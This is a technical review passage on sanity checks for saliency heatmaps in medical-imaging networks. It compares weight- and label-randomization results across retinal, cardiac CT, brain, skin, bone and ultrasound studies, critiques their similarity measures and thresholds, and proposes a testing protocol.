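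The seven passes are less informative than they seem, because a low correlation after label scrambling could come from retraining alone. Sigut and colleagues compared networks of the same architecture trained on different parts of the correctly labelled data. For VGG19 and Inception v3, the median correlations were generally between 0 and 0.25, so heatmaps had little in common even when the networks had all learned to detect glaucoma. The two failures are harder to dismiss, but neither has a baseline of its own because the researchers had dropped both methods before making this comparison.

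### Cardiac CT

Tetralogy of Fallot is a congenital heart defect with four features: a hole between the two lower chambers, an aorta that sits over the hole, a narrowed outflow from the right ventricle to the lungs, and a thickened right ventricle. In *Confounder-Matched Deep Learning on Cardiac CT*, Karimov, Zaim Gökbay and Baş (2026) studied 42 children with the condition and 42 without it, matched by age and sex. Most were infants. The researchers cut four boxes from each scan, one for each feature, and trained a separate ResNet18 for each box, starting from ImageNet weights. The average of the four predictions had an AUC of 0.829.

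Grad-CAM responded to both kinds of randomization:

| Comparison with the trained network's heatmap | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| The same heatmap | 1.0 |
| Final convolutional block randomized, at the start of the cascade | −0.024 (floor for random against random: 0.010) |
| A single earlier block randomized | 0.17 to 0.27 |
| Network retrained on permuted labels | 0.208 ± 0.068 |

Randomizing the final block alone removed all agreement, as expected for a heatmap computed from that block. Retraining on permuted labels left a correlation of about 0.2. Shared ImageNet filters and the similar layout of every scan could both contribute to this remaining correlation. The results section doesn't report the correlation between two networks trained on the true labels, so it is unclear how much of the drop from 1.0 was caused by permuting the labels. It also doesn't give the training accuracy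 on the permuted labels, though Na and Ahn's larger network memorized its permuted labels in a run of similar length.

Karimov and colleagues then tested whether the heatmaps were faithful, using deletion and insertion tests and two null maps. The first null map was a central blob as wide as the typical heatmap. It was needed because the software had already cropped each scan around the heart, so any method that favours the centre would look plausible. The second was random noise at Grad-CAM's resolution, which was only 4 by 4 for this network.

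Four boxes, each evaluated with the deletion and insertion tests, gave eight comparisons between Grad-CAM and each null map. Grad-CAM did better than the blob in all eight, significantly so in seven. Against random noise, it was significantly better in two, significantly worse in two and indistinguishable in four. For the box meant to cover the hole between the chambers, Grad-CAM did better than the noise on the deletion test but worse on the insertion test.

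The heatmaps passed both randomization tests, but they ranked parts of the scan no more reliably than noise did. The researchers therefore do not claim that the heatmaps localize the defect. They suspect the coarse grid made the rankings unreliable, because each of its 16 cells spans a quarter of the box in both directions, which is wider than the hole in an infant's heart.

Some of the boxes were also in the wrong place. Two physicians marked the four features on the scans, and the slices given to the outflow network contained the marked site in only 0.6 per cent of cases. That network still had an AUC of 0.800. Its heatmaps could respond to the labels, but they could almost never fall on the narrowed outflow because the slices rarely included it.

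To get better evidence of what a network used, Karimov and colleagues took a separate network trained on the whole heart, covered small cubes of the scan in turn, and recorded how far the predicted probability fell. Covering the marked hole lowered the probability 2.88 times as much as covering tissue at a similar distance from the centre. The ratio was 1.81 for the aorta and 4.13 for the right ventricle, but the outflow showed no significant effect. The whole-heart network therefore responded to relevant anatomy, but this does not validate the Grad-CAM maps of the other four networks.

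### Brain activity

The best-documented label test used functional MRI, which records brain activity, and its labels were mental states, not diagnoses. In *Benchmarking explanation methods for mental state decoding with deep learning models*, Thomas, Ré and Poldrack (2023) trained networks on three datasets to identify, for example, which body part a person was moving, and tested nine saliency methods.

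For the scrambled labels they dropped their usual stopping rule and trained for 1,000 passes, compared with at most 100 for the original networks.

| Dataset | Accuracy on scrambled training labels | Accuracy on validation data | Chance with equal classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pain or social rejection | 94.9% | 55.3% | 50% |
| Body movements | 76.0% | 22.5% | 20% |
| Type of picture viewed | 84.0% | 17.5% | 25% |

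The networks had clearly memorised many labels without learning anything general. None quite reached the 95 per cent training accuracy that Adebayo and colleagues had required, though, and the movement network fell well short. Thomas and colleagues found that heatmaps varied little between ten networks trained on the true labels, so retraining alone is less likely to explain the changes they saw than those in the glaucoma study.

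The researchers measured similarity by mutual information, which is how much the values in one map reveal about the values in another. Maps from the gradient, Guided Backpropagation, Guided Grad-CAM and DeepLift SHAP changed most, both with scrambled labels and with random weights. Maps from SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, DeepLift, Input × Gradient and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) changed less. Input × Gradient multiplies each gradient value by the matching input value, and LRP divides the network's score among its units layer by layer. DeepLift explains the difference between the network's output for an image and its output for a neutral reference, and DeepLift SHAP averages this over many references. The researchers used DeepLift as the standard for the other methods, so a method failed if it was not clearly more sensitive than DeepLift, though its heatmaps may still have changed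 a good deal.

Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal (2023), in *An empirical comparison of deep learning explainability approaches for EEG*, got nearly opposite results with simulated recordings of the brain's electrical activity. Because they had generated the signals, they knew which features distinguished the classes. The gradient, Guided Backpropagation and Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, produced similar heatmaps with true and randomized labels. The heatmaps from DeepLift, Grad-CAM, Input × Gradient and LRP differed between the two sets of labels.

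The simulation also shows why accurate localization is not enough. When the task was to find where on the scalp a signal appeared, the heatmaps from Score-CAM and Grad-CAM++ were among those that best matched the true location, but also among those that changed least when the labels were random.

The table lists the methods that at least two of the five studies tested. Each study had its own standard for passing. A dash means the study did not test the method or did not state a clear result.

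| Method | Chest films | Retina | Cardiac CT | Functional MRI | Simulated EEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Pass | Pass | Pass | – | Pass |
| Gradient | Fail | Pass | – | Pass | Fail |
| Guided Backpropagation | – | Fail | – | Pass | Fail |
| Guided Grad-CAM | – | – | – | Pass | – |
| Score-CAM | – | Fail | – | – | Fail |
| SmoothGrad | – | Pass | – | Fail | – |
| Integrated Gradients | – | Pass | – | Fail | – |
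| DeepLift | – | – | – | Fail | Pass |
| LRP | – | – | – | Fail | Pass |
| Input × Gradient | – | – | – | Fail | Pass |

Grad-CAM passed in all four studies that tested it, three of them on clinical images. The results of the functional MRI and EEG studies conflict for all five methods on which both gave a clear result. Part of the disagreement probably comes from the scoring, because Thomas and colleagues compared each method against DeepLift, whereas Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal flagged any method whose similarity score stayed above a fixed threshold of 0.3. ImageNet pretraining cannot be the reason, since both studies used small networks built for brain data.

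## Do the results hold for skin, bone, brain and other images?

Arun and colleagues ran their weight-randomization tests only on chest X-rays, which have features that could affect the results. They are grey and share nearly the same layout, and the ribs and heart have strong edges that a heatmap could copy. A close-up of a mole has colour and no bones, and a radiograph of a hand looks little like one of an upper arm.

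Grad-CAM's good results on chest images mostly hold for other images. It passed weight-randomization tests on skin, retina and heart images, though two reports on the same collection of arm and hand radiographs give conflicting results. For the other methods, results on chest images don't reliably predict results on other images. Many of the passes are weak evidence because several studies set no threshold for failure.

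### Skin lesions

Some heatmaps in the 2018 experiments resembled the output of an edge detector. This is a particular problem for skin cancer because doctors often use features at a lesion's border to diagnose melanoma, so a heatmap that outlines every lesion could look medically sensible even if the network had learned nothing. Young, Booth and colleagues (2019), in *Deep neural network or dermatologist?*, ran their own weight test for this reason.

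They took 5,403 images of harmless moles and 614 of melanomas from HAM10000, a public collection of dermoscopy images (magnified photographs of skin). They set aside 200 of each for testing and trained 30 Inception networks on different subsets of the rest, with different training settings. All 30 started from ImageNet weights, and their average AUC was 0.85.

The study tested Grad-CAM and Kernel SHAP, a method based on Shapley values from game theory. Shapley values divide a team's winnings among its players according to what each contributes. For a heatmap, the players can be regions of the image. If $v(S)$ is the network's output when only the regions in the set $S$ are visible, and the image has $d$ regions, the score for region $i$ is

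$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\not\ni i}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big)$$

This is the average change in the output when region $i$ appears, over all possible orders of the regions. With 50 regions, the sum has about 560 trillion terms, so Kernel SHAP estimates it from a random sample of sets.

Young and colleagues picked one of the 30 networks at random and randomized selected layers, moving from the output towards the input. They compared the new heatmaps with the originals by eye and by SSIM, averaged over all images:

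| Fall in SSIM | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 23% | 4% | 3% | 2% | 4% |
| Kernel SHAP | 17% | 3% | 5% | 3% | 7% |

The researchers concluded that Grad-CAM and Kernel SHAP both depend on the model's weights and so pass the randomization check. It is unclear whether the drops in SSIM are cumulative. If each drop is measured from the previous step, the final SSIM was about 0.67 for Grad-CAM and 0.69 for Kernel SHAP. If the researchers randomized each layer separately, most layers hardly affected the heatmaps.

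The study had no pass threshold, but another of its checks helps in judging the size of the falls. The researchers ran each method twice on the same network and image. Grad-CAM gave identical heatmaps, but Kernel SHAP samples randomly, and its paired heatmaps had an average SSIM of 0.92. Up to 8 points of Kernel SHAP's first fall could therefore be sampling noise.

Second, they compared heatmaps from three trained networks with the same AUC, and the SSIM varied by 20 per cent on average. The first step of randomization changed Grad-CAM's heatmaps slightly more than switching to another trained network did, and Kernel SHAP's slightly less. If the falls in SSIM add up, they total about a third for each method, which is more than either baseline. The heatmaps therefore probably depend on the weights, although much of their structure may be unaffected by them.

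Requiring only a fall in SSIM is a very lenient test, since almost any change to a heatmap brings its SSIM below 1. On the pneumothorax films, XRAI's SSIM also fell, by 19 per cent, but it still clearly failed Arun and colleagues' degradation threshold. To apply their rule to skin, researchers would need the average SSIM between heatmaps of different lesions. That average could be high if most lesions sit near the centre of the image, so it is hard to guess whether 0.67 would pass.

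Researchers still reason this way. *Automatic Childhood Pneumonia Diagnosis Based on Multi-Model Feature Fusion* randomized three networks (VGG-19, ResNet-50 and MobileNet-V2) and took "a clear reduction in SSIM" as confirmation that Grad-CAM's heatmaps were reliable.

Young and colleagues were more cautious about what passing a sanity check means. All 30 networks misclassified one mole as a melanoma, and the Grad-CAM heatmap covered almost the entire lesion. The researchers considered this heatmap clinically meaningless. In another example, a network with an AUC of 0.85 classified a melanoma as a mole with 0.996 confidence, and its heatmaps highlighted the dark corners of the photograph. The researchers suggest that a heatmap highlighting an irrelevant area could be a reason to ignore the prediction, but that highlighting the lesion is not yet enough reason to trust it.

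### Arm and hand radiographs

Venkatesh, Mutasa and colleagues tested six saliency methods on bone radiographs and published two sets of results. Their 2022 conference abstract, *Can We Trust Saliency Maps to “Explain” Deep Learning Algorithms*, used MURA, a Stanford collection of 40,561 radiographs of the arm, from hand to shoulder. They trained Inception v3 and DenseNet-121 to recognise abnormal radiographs, including those showing fractures or metal implants, and held out 1,276 radiographs for testing, half of them abnormal.

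The journal article followed two years later. Venkatesh, Mutasa and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-Based Saliency Maps Are Not Trustworthy Visual Explanations*, tested the same six methods on networks trained on the same collection. Four of the six results had changed. The table sets them beside the chest results:

| Method | Arm and hand, 2022 | Arm and hand, 2024 | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
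| Grad-CAM | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Gradient | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Integrated Gradients | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| SmoothGrad | Fail | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Smooth Integrated Gradients | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| XRAI | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail |

No method has the same result in all four columns. The two arm and hand columns match on only two methods, and each matches either chest column on at most three. If coin tosses decided the results, any two columns would match on three methods on average.

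The 2022 study follows the framework of Arun and colleagues, who used SSIM and a degradation threshold, but its abstract does not specify a similarity measure or threshold. The 2024 abstract lists the methods that passed but gives no scores or thresholds. The changes could therefore come from a new definition of the test, new networks, or borderline results like the three on pneumothorax films.

The pass rules for the other criteria are also hard to reconstruct. In the 2022 study, Integrated Gradients passed the weight, repeatability and reproducibility tests. It must have failed on localization, because no method met all four criteria. But the abstract describes the localization of all six methods as reasonable.

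No method in the 2024 article met all four criteria either. SmoothGrad passed the weight test but had the lowest score of the six methods on each of the other three criteria, so a pass on the weight test can mean little. Venkatesh and colleagues measured agreement between heatmaps by intersection over union, the area that two regions share divided by the total area they cover. SmoothGrad scored 0.427 between two networks of the same architecture and 0.250 between different architectures, compared with an average of 0.613 for the radiologists. If a method's heatmaps change this much between two working networks, they will probably also change when the weights are random.

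Neither report included Guided Backpropagation, so the MURA results do not show whether the failure that Adebayo and colleagues saw on one hand radiograph was typical of bone images.

### Ultrasound

Zeng, Perti and colleagues (2025), in *LAYER*, used a weight test to support a claim about the causes of low back pain. Their study of myofascial pain, which arises in muscle and surrounding tissue, included 113 people, 72 of them with chronic low back pain. They had 2,613 three-dimensional B-mode (ordinary greyscale ultrasound) scans, 1,392 of them paired with a shear-wave scan, which measures tissue stiffness.

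One network divided each scan into six tissue layers, including skin, fat, muscle and the deep fascial membrane, a sheet of connective tissue. A second network, the classifier, predicted whether the scan came from a painful site. LAYER scores each tissue layer by hiding it and recording how much the classifier's output changes. If $I$ is the scan, $M_i$ the mask that covers layer $i$, and $z$ the classifier's output on the log-odds scale, the score is

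$$SS_i=\big|\,z(I)-z\big(I\odot(1-M_i)\big)\big|$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the two images voxel by voxel, so that the hidden layer becomes zero.

In B-mode scans, the deep fascial membrane had the highest score (0.420), followed by muscle (0.279). Zeng and colleagues present this as a challenge to the usual focus on muscle in back pain research.

For the weight test, they replaced the classifier's weights with random values and recomputed the scores. The average score dropped from 0.125 to 0.0000845, a factor of about 1,480, though a figure caption in the same paper gives a factor of more than 2,400. They concluded that LAYER's explanations come from what the network learned and not from the structure of the image.

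This conclusion does not follow, because the average measures how large the scores are, not which tissue scores highest. Suppose the trained network gives three tissue layers scores of 0.42, 0.28 and 0.21, and the random network gives them 0.00042, 0.00028 and 0.00021. The average has fallen a thousandfold, but the ranking is identical. If software scales the colours to each heatmap's own maximum, the two heatmaps will look the same. Two heatmaps can also have the same average but highlight opposite ends of the scan.

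The size of the drop also depends on the scale of the random values the researchers draw. In a network whose final layer multiplies its inputs by weights and adds a constant, the constant cancels out of $SS_i$, so multiplying the final weights by 10 makes every score 10 times as large. Larger random values would have given a smaller drop without changing the ranking.

The measures that Adebayo and colleagues used in 2018 mostly avoid this problem. The technical review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) lists them as Spearman rank correlation, SSIM and the Pearson correlation of histograms of gradients, which describe the directions of edges in a map. Neither correlation changes if every value in one heatmap shrinks by the same factor. SSIM can change, so researchers need to put both heatmaps on the same scale before computing it.

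For LAYER, a suitable test would be the rank correlation between the six layer scores before and after randomization. The main text reports that the scores of individual layers dropped substantially, but it does not compare their order. Part of the order may survive, because hiding a thick layer removes more of the scan than hiding a thin one and so may change even a random network's output more. The researchers acknowledge that layer size can influence the scores. In the trained network, muscle had the second-highest score in B-mode but the lowest once they divided by volume.

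The first network draws the outlines in a LAYER heatmap, so, like XRAI's regions, they stay the same when the classifier's weights are random.

LAYER depends on the classifier's weights, because each score is a difference between two of the classifier's outputs, but it is unclear whether its ranking of the tissues comes from training. Zeng and colleagues also ran deletion and insertion tests, in which LAYER did better than Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. These results are better evidence for the ranking, but the deletion test favours LAYER because it begins by removing the top-ranked layer, which LAYER defines as the one whose removal changes the output most.

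### Retinal photographs

The scoring in the glaucoma study by Sigut and colleagues does measure location. They set the cut-off for the strongest pixels relative to each heatmap's maximum, so making the whole heatmap fainter would not affect the result. They also pooled the values from all test images before computing each correlation. If a method had favoured the same region before and after randomization, the correlation would have been higher, but it was low for all nine methods.

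These passes are more convincing than those for skin or ultrasound, but they apply only to large regions. A heatmap could keep its fine detail, such as the outlines of blood vessels, and still pass because its strongest values moved from one region to another. This might be why Guided Backpropagation passed here after failing in 2018, when Adebayo and colleagues compared whole images.

In the qZACH-ViT study of retinal scans, by contrast, whether the heatmaps seemed to change depended on the measure.

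### Brain scans

Researchers often don't check their brain heatmaps, or check them with something other than a randomization test. *More than just a heatmap* (Muhammad and Bendechache, 2025) lists ten MRI and ultrasound studies that explained their networks with methods such as Grad-CAM and SHAP, and marks none as having evaluated the explanations. The paper's own measure, XAlign, scores how well a heatmap matches an expert's outline of the tumour, so it tests localization, not whether the heatmap depends on the network's weights.

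*From Classification to Clinical Trust*, a study of brain tumours on MRI, tested four kinds of heatmap by hiding the tenth of voxels that each ranked highest. For all four, this lowered the network's confidence more than hiding random voxels did. The best kind placed its highest value inside the tumour in 80.2 per cent of cases, compared with about 1.8 per cent for a random guess.

Such results cannot replace a weight test. A program that marked the brightest tissue might also find many tumours without using the network, and hiding a tumour would probably still lower the network's confidence. A weight test would reveal this, because the program's heatmaps would not change when the network's weights were randomized.

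*Constructing personalized characterizations of structural brain aberrations in patients with dementia* uses random weights as a baseline rather than as a pass-or-fail test. The researchers made LRP heatmaps with a network that detects dementia on MRI. They also made three kinds of baseline heatmaps, which they expected to show no significant association with dementia. One kind used scrambled input images, and another used a network with random weights. They compared the heatmaps with existing knowledge of where dementia damages the brain, and tested how much the highlighted regions mattered for the prediction.

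This comparison with known pathology is in one way stricter than the usual weight test. A heatmap could change completely when the weights are randomized and still fall on the regions that dementia damages, for instance because they stand out in the image. The usual test would count that as a pass, but the comparison could show that the trained network's heatmap was no better than the random one's.

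For functional MRI there is a conventional weight test, by Thomas and colleagues, but they judged each method relative to DeepLift.

### Results by type of image

The table lists the weight tests outside the chest. It leaves out the dementia study, which used random weights only as a baseline.

| Image | Passed | Failed | Basis for the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions (2019) | Grad-CAM, Kernel SHAP | – | Fall in SSIM, no threshold |
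| Hand radiograph (2018) | – | Guided Backpropagation | One image, judged by eye |
| Arm and hand radiographs (2022) | Gradient, Integrated Gradients, Smooth Integrated Gradients | Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad, XRAI | Framework of the chest study, threshold not given |
| Arm and hand radiographs (2024) | Grad-CAM, gradient, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, XRAI | Smooth Integrated Gradients | Threshold not given |
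| Ultrasound of the lower back (2025) | LAYER | – | Fall in average score |
| Retinal photographs (2023) | All nine methods | – | Low rank correlation across seven regions |
| Retinal scans (2026) | Built-in heatmaps, by overlap of top areas | Built-in heatmaps, by cosine similarity | Two measures that disagree |
| Cardiac CT (2026) | Grad-CAM | – | Rank correlation close to that between two random networks |
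| Functional MRI (2023) | Gradient, Guided Backpropagation, Guided Grad-CAM, DeepLift SHAP | SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, DeepLift, Input × Gradient, LRP | Mutual information, relative to DeepLift |

Retinal photographs have the firmest results, which come from 20 networks of four architectures. Skin, ultrasound and CT images have barely been tested. The skin result comes from one network, the CT result from scans of 84 children and a single method, and the ultrasound result from a measure that cannot detect whether the heatmap moved. Structural brain MRI has a comparison with random weights but no pass or fail result in the table. None of these studies used mammograms or pathology slides. The chest results were a poor predictor of those for arms and hands, so a method's results on other images are little guide to how it would perform on mammograms or pathology slides.

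## Why does the same method pass in one study and fail in another, and how should the test be run?

Weight-randomization tests have given contradictory results in at least three cases. Guided Backpropagation failed in 2018, when Adebayo and colleagues tested it on photographs and one hand radiograph, but it passed on both sets of chest films in 2021. The plain gradient failed on the RSNA pneumonia films in 2020 but passed in 2021, when the same group tested it on films from the same collection. Grad-CAM and XRAI failed on the Stanford arm and hand radiographs in 2022 and passed in 2024.

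Much of this disagreement probably comes from how researchers ran and scored the test. They used different similarity measures, set different pass marks (or none) and sometimes randomized different parts of the network. Some of the disagreement may come from the networks themselves, because retraining can change a heatmap more than randomization does. The two bone reports are the hardest to reconcile, since neither abstract gives scores or a threshold.

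### The similarity measure

*qZACH-ViT*, which describes a small vision transformer with a built-in heatmap, gives the clearest numerical example. The network cuts an image into 196 patches, scores each patch for each diagnosis and averages the scores to get its output. To make the heatmap, a softmax function converts the patch scores into positive values that add up to 1.

The randomization test covered 28 images, four from each of seven collections, which include chest radiographs, CT slices, skin lesions and retinal scans. It compared heatmaps before and after a full replacement of the weights, for the built-in method and five others:

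| Method | Cosine similarity | Rank correlation | Overlap of the top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in heatmap | 0.963 | −0.163 | 0.109 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.628 | 0.086 | 0.225 |
| Grad-CAM, adapted to transformers | 0.919 | 0.028 | 0.189 |
| Attention rollout | 0.861 | 0.158 | 0.259 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 1.000 | −0.130 | 0.141 |
| RISE | 0.999 | −0.076 | 0.096 |

Attention rollout combines the transformer's attention weights across layers to estimate how much each patch contributes, and the gradient version also uses gradients. RISE hides random parts of the image and records how the output changes.

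With a pass mark of 0.5, all six methods fail on cosine similarity and pass on the other two measures. The measures also rank the methods differently. Integrated Gradients maps changed the most by cosine similarity but the second least by top-tenth overlap. The paper calls Integrated Gradients the most clearly sensitive method on all four of its measures (the fourth is a distance between distributions), but the paper's table contradicts this.

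Cosine similarity is high here because the heatmaps are positive everywhere and nearly flat. Write $c_a$ and $c_b$ for the standard deviation of each map divided by its mean, and $r$ for the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the maps. Then

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{1+r\,c_a c_b}{\sqrt{(1+c_a^2)(1+c_b^2)}}$$

If two maps are uncorrelated ($r=0$) and each has a standard deviation of 20 per cent of its mean, their cosine similarity is $1/1.04$, or about 0.96. Nearly flat maps therefore score close to 1 whatever their pattern. Subtracting each map's mean first prevents this, because the cosine then equals $r$.

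The overlap figure is easier to interpret. Two random sets of 20 patches, about a tenth of the 196, share two on average, so chance overlap is about 0.10. Over 28 images, the standard error would be about 0.012 if the patches were independent, and larger for smooth maps because their neighbouring patches have similar values. The built-in heatmap and RISE are at chance level, while Integrated Gradients and attention rollout probably kept some of their original hot spots.

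For a clinician, overlap is the more relevant measure in this case. Clinicians look at the red area of a map, and even a nearly flat map gets one because display software usually stretches the colours to fit each map's own range. After randomization, the red area was in a different part of the image.

SSIM has a related problem with coarse maps. Stretching a 10 by 10 Grad-CAM grid to 300 pixels makes each cell 30 pixels wide, but SSIM windows are usually only 7 to 11 pixels wide. Values therefore vary little within most windows, and such windows score close to 1. This may be why Grad-CAM's SSIM scores were close to Guided Backpropagation's in 2018, although other measures showed that Grad-CAM's maps had clearly changed.

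### Signed or absolute values

A heatmap can also pass or fail depending on whether the comparison keeps the signs of its values. Adebayo and colleagues examined this by multiplying one image $x$ by two unrelated random vectors, $u$ and $v$. The two products represent the maps that a method such as Integrated Gradients would produce from two unrelated networks.

The signs of $u$ and $v$ are independent, so the signed correlation between the products averages zero. The absolute values, $|x||u|$ and $|x||v|$, still share the factor $|x|$. Taking logarithms leaves the order of the pixels unchanged and turns the products into sums, whose correlation is

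$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\log|x|)}{\mathrm{Var}(\log|x|)+\mathrm{Var}(\log|u|)}$$

If the random values come from a normal distribution centred on zero, $\mathrm{Var}(\log|u|)$ is $\pi^2/8$, or about 1.23. For an image whose log brightness has a variance of 1, the correlation is about 0.45, and more contrast raises it. Once the signs are removed, the image alone can therefore make two unrelated maps look moderately similar.

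The handling of signs may also explain the contradictory results for gradient maps of pneumonia. In 2021, Arun and colleagues kept the signs and used SSIM, whereas in 2020 the group had used rank correlation and the Dice score, with no set pass mark. On photographs, with the same architecture, the gradient's signed rank correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as randomization began. A high signed correlation on chest films would have been surprising, so the 2020 comparison may have used absolute values. The Dice score, which is insensitive when maps overlap poorly with the disease, could have added to the difference.

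Using signed values does not explain the conflicting results for Guided Backpropagation, because the 2018 SSIM scores on photographs were also computed from signed maps. But if clinical software shows only absolute values in its overlay, a pass with signed values does not apply to what the clinician sees.

### The pass mark and the scale of the values

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues judged that Guided Backpropagation failed because its maps hardly changed under randomization, but they set no pass mark. On chest X-rays, the method needed only to score below the degradation threshold to pass.

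That threshold is lenient for a method that copies its input, which is the fault the test should catch. Chest films look more alike than photographs of a bird and a bus do, so partial copies of two chest films will resemble each other. This resemblance raises the threshold and makes it easier for the method to pass.

Scale may have helped too. If one map has the same pattern as another but every value is $k$ times larger, SSIM without its constants is

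$$\left(\frac{2k}{1+k^2}\right)^2$$

The SSIM between a map and the same map multiplied by $k$ is about 0.64 for $k=2$ and only 0.04 for $k=10$. Random weights can easily change the size of a gradient that much, so SSIM can fall sharply even though the pattern is intact. Adebayo and colleagues normalized their maps to a range of −1 to 1. If the SSIM scores for the chest images were computed from raw values, a change of scale could account for part of Guided Backpropagation's drop.

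With any fixed pass mark, a small difference in score can also turn a pass into a fail, as the pneumothorax results near the mark show. This might also explain why the results changed between the two bone reports, but without the scores, we can't tell from either report whether Grad-CAM or XRAI responds to the weights on bone images.

### How much of the network is random

Adebayo and colleagues replaced the filter weights, biases and normalization settings in each block of Inception v3 with random values from a truncated normal distribution. They got identical results when they repeated the test with a uniform distribution. The depth of the randomization can matter much more than the distribution of the random values.

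*Classification of Foot-and-Mouth and Lumpy Skin Disease in Cattle* (Valerio and Ticona, 2026) shows this well. The study used six pretrained image networks, three convolutional and three vision transformers, to classify photographs of cattle as healthy or as having foot-and-mouth disease or lumpy skin disease. The researchers kept the pretrained weights fixed and trained only a final linear layer, the head, on top of each network. For the transformers, they made some heatmaps by multiplying gradients by activations and others with LeGrad, a method based on gradients of the attention layers.

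Randomizing only the last block of a transformer left LeGrad's maps with a correlation of 0.938 to 0.958 with the originals, even though the predicted class changed in 4 to 8 of the 12 images, depending on the network. After the whole network was randomized, the correlation was between −0.060 and 0.122. LeGrad would therefore have passed in a study that ran only full randomization and failed in one that stopped after the last block. LeGrad combines information from several layers, which is probably why randomizing one block changed its maps so little.

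Guided Backpropagation behaved similarly on chest films, where it passed only at the last step of the cascade. Both methods depend on some of the network's weights but respond little to those in the layers nearest the output. This is a serious weakness for clinicians, because the overlay can stay the same when the model's diagnosis changes.

Pretraining also affects what the test can show. *Automatic Childhood Pneumonia Diagnosis Based on Multi-Model Feature Fusion* reports a cascading test on VGG-19, but the final version of that network kept all its convolutional layers frozen at their ImageNet weights. The test randomized selected convolutional layers, so for VGG-19 it erased only filters learned from photographs. The heatmaps changed, but this cannot show that they depended on what the network had learned about pneumonia.

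### Differences between trained networks

A fall in similarity is hard to interpret unless researchers know how much the heatmaps from two good networks differ. Arun and colleagues measured this in a separate repeatability test by training Inception v3 twice on the same films and comparing the heatmaps by SSIM. Some of the pass or fail verdicts look different when the randomization scores are compared with these repeatability scores.

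On pneumonia films, SmoothGrad's maps of the same patient from the two trained networks had an SSIM of 0.270, lower than the 0.315 between one network's maps of two different patients. The randomization test used 0.315 as its threshold, and scores below it passed. SmoothGrad passed with a score of 0.253, but comparing the two trained networks would also have given a pass, so this result is not evidence that its maps reflect training.

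On pneumothorax films, the original network's maps were more similar to those of a network with random weights than to those of a second trained network. XRAI's similarity scores were 0.814 for the random network and 0.643 for the second trained network, and SmoothGrad's were 0.565 and 0.176. This may be because training makes each network's map highlight particular regions, which differ between training runs, while a random network's map mostly reflects the film itself.

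These differences could also explain the two results on gradient maps of pneumonia. Each of the group's randomization tests started from one trained network per disease, and the two papers used different networks. Testing a second network in each study would have shown how much the result depended on the network used.

### Two objections to the test

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) argue in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations* that a partly randomized network should still produce some of its original heatmap. Randomizing from the output downwards leaves the lower layers intact. A feature map with large values will probably still contribute strongly to the output after the layers above it are randomized, so a faithful heatmap would still highlight the same places.

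This weakens conclusions drawn partway through a cascade, including the criticism that Guided Backpropagation's chest maps persisted until the last step. It may also partly explain LeGrad's near-perfect stability, because most of each transformer was still intact. But the gradient–activation maps of the same transformers lost almost all their correlation at that point, so the intact lower layers probably don't fully explain LeGrad's result. The argument does not apply to methods that failed with every layer randomized, such as XRAI on chest films or Guided Backpropagation on the hand radiograph.

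Binder and colleagues also show that uninformative maps with no correlation between pixels score very well on these tests. Noisier maps therefore have an advantage, and the size of the drop in similarity is a poor way to rank methods.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that a sound method can fail the test because of the task. In many test images, the object to be recognized is also the most conspicuous one, so a trained network and a random one may both respond to it. Their saliency maps would then be alike even if the method is sound. A conspicuous pneumonia can have the same effect.

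The objection makes it less certain that a failure is the method's fault, and XRAI might do better on a task with a less conspicuous target. But in medical use, the overlay is still not evidence for the diagnosis. A fairer test of the method would train two networks on the same films to detect findings in different places, such as an enlarged heart and a collapsed lung. A good method should then give clearly different maps for a patient who has both.

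### A protocol

A test that avoids most of these problems needs two reference values. The ceiling, $C$, is the average similarity between maps of the same image from two equivalent trained networks. The floor, $F$, is the degradation threshold. If $R$ is the average similarity after randomization, the share of the available range that the method has lost is

$$P=\frac{C-R}{C-F}$$

$P$ is 0 if randomization changes the map no more than retraining does, and 1 if the similarity score falls to the floor. For XRAI on pneumonia films, the ceiling was 0.836, the floor was 0.646, and the score after randomization was 0.723, so $P$ is 0.59. XRAI failed the test even though randomization removed more than half of the similarity that was specific to the patient and repeatable between networks.

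The steps are as follows:

1. **Fix the rules first.** Choose the measures and the pass rule before computing any scores. Test the map in the form that clinicians will see, with the same treatment of signs, and put all maps on a common scale.
2. **Use enough patients.** If SSIM has a standard deviation of 0.2 between images, the 95 per cent interval around the average is about ±0.32 with 4 images and ±0.04 with 100. Include wrong predictions as well as correct ones, because clinicians will see overlays for both.
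3. **Measure the ceiling.** Train at least two more networks on the same data with different random seeds, check that they diagnose equally well, and compare their maps for the same patients. If the ceiling is no higher than the floor, the measure cannot give a verdict.
4. **Measure the floor.** Compare maps of different patients with the same diagnosis and the same type of scan.
5. **Add null maps.** Compare the original maps with a central blob and with random noise at the method's own resolution, the two kinds of null map in the cardiac CT study. They contain nothing from the scan, so they give a stricter floor for methods that copy the image.
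6. **Randomize in stages.** Randomize the final layer, then the whole network, and draw several sets of random weights. For a pretrained network, also restore the pretrained weights, which removes only what the network learned from the medical images. At each stage, record how many predictions changed and how many maps came out blank.
7. **Use more than one measure.** Signed rank correlation, SSIM and top-tenth overlap have different weaknesses. Compare coarse maps on their original grid as well as after enlargement.
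8. **Put an interval on the difference.** For each patient, subtract the similarity to another patient's map from the similarity after randomization. Resample the patients many times to get a 95 per cent interval for the average difference.

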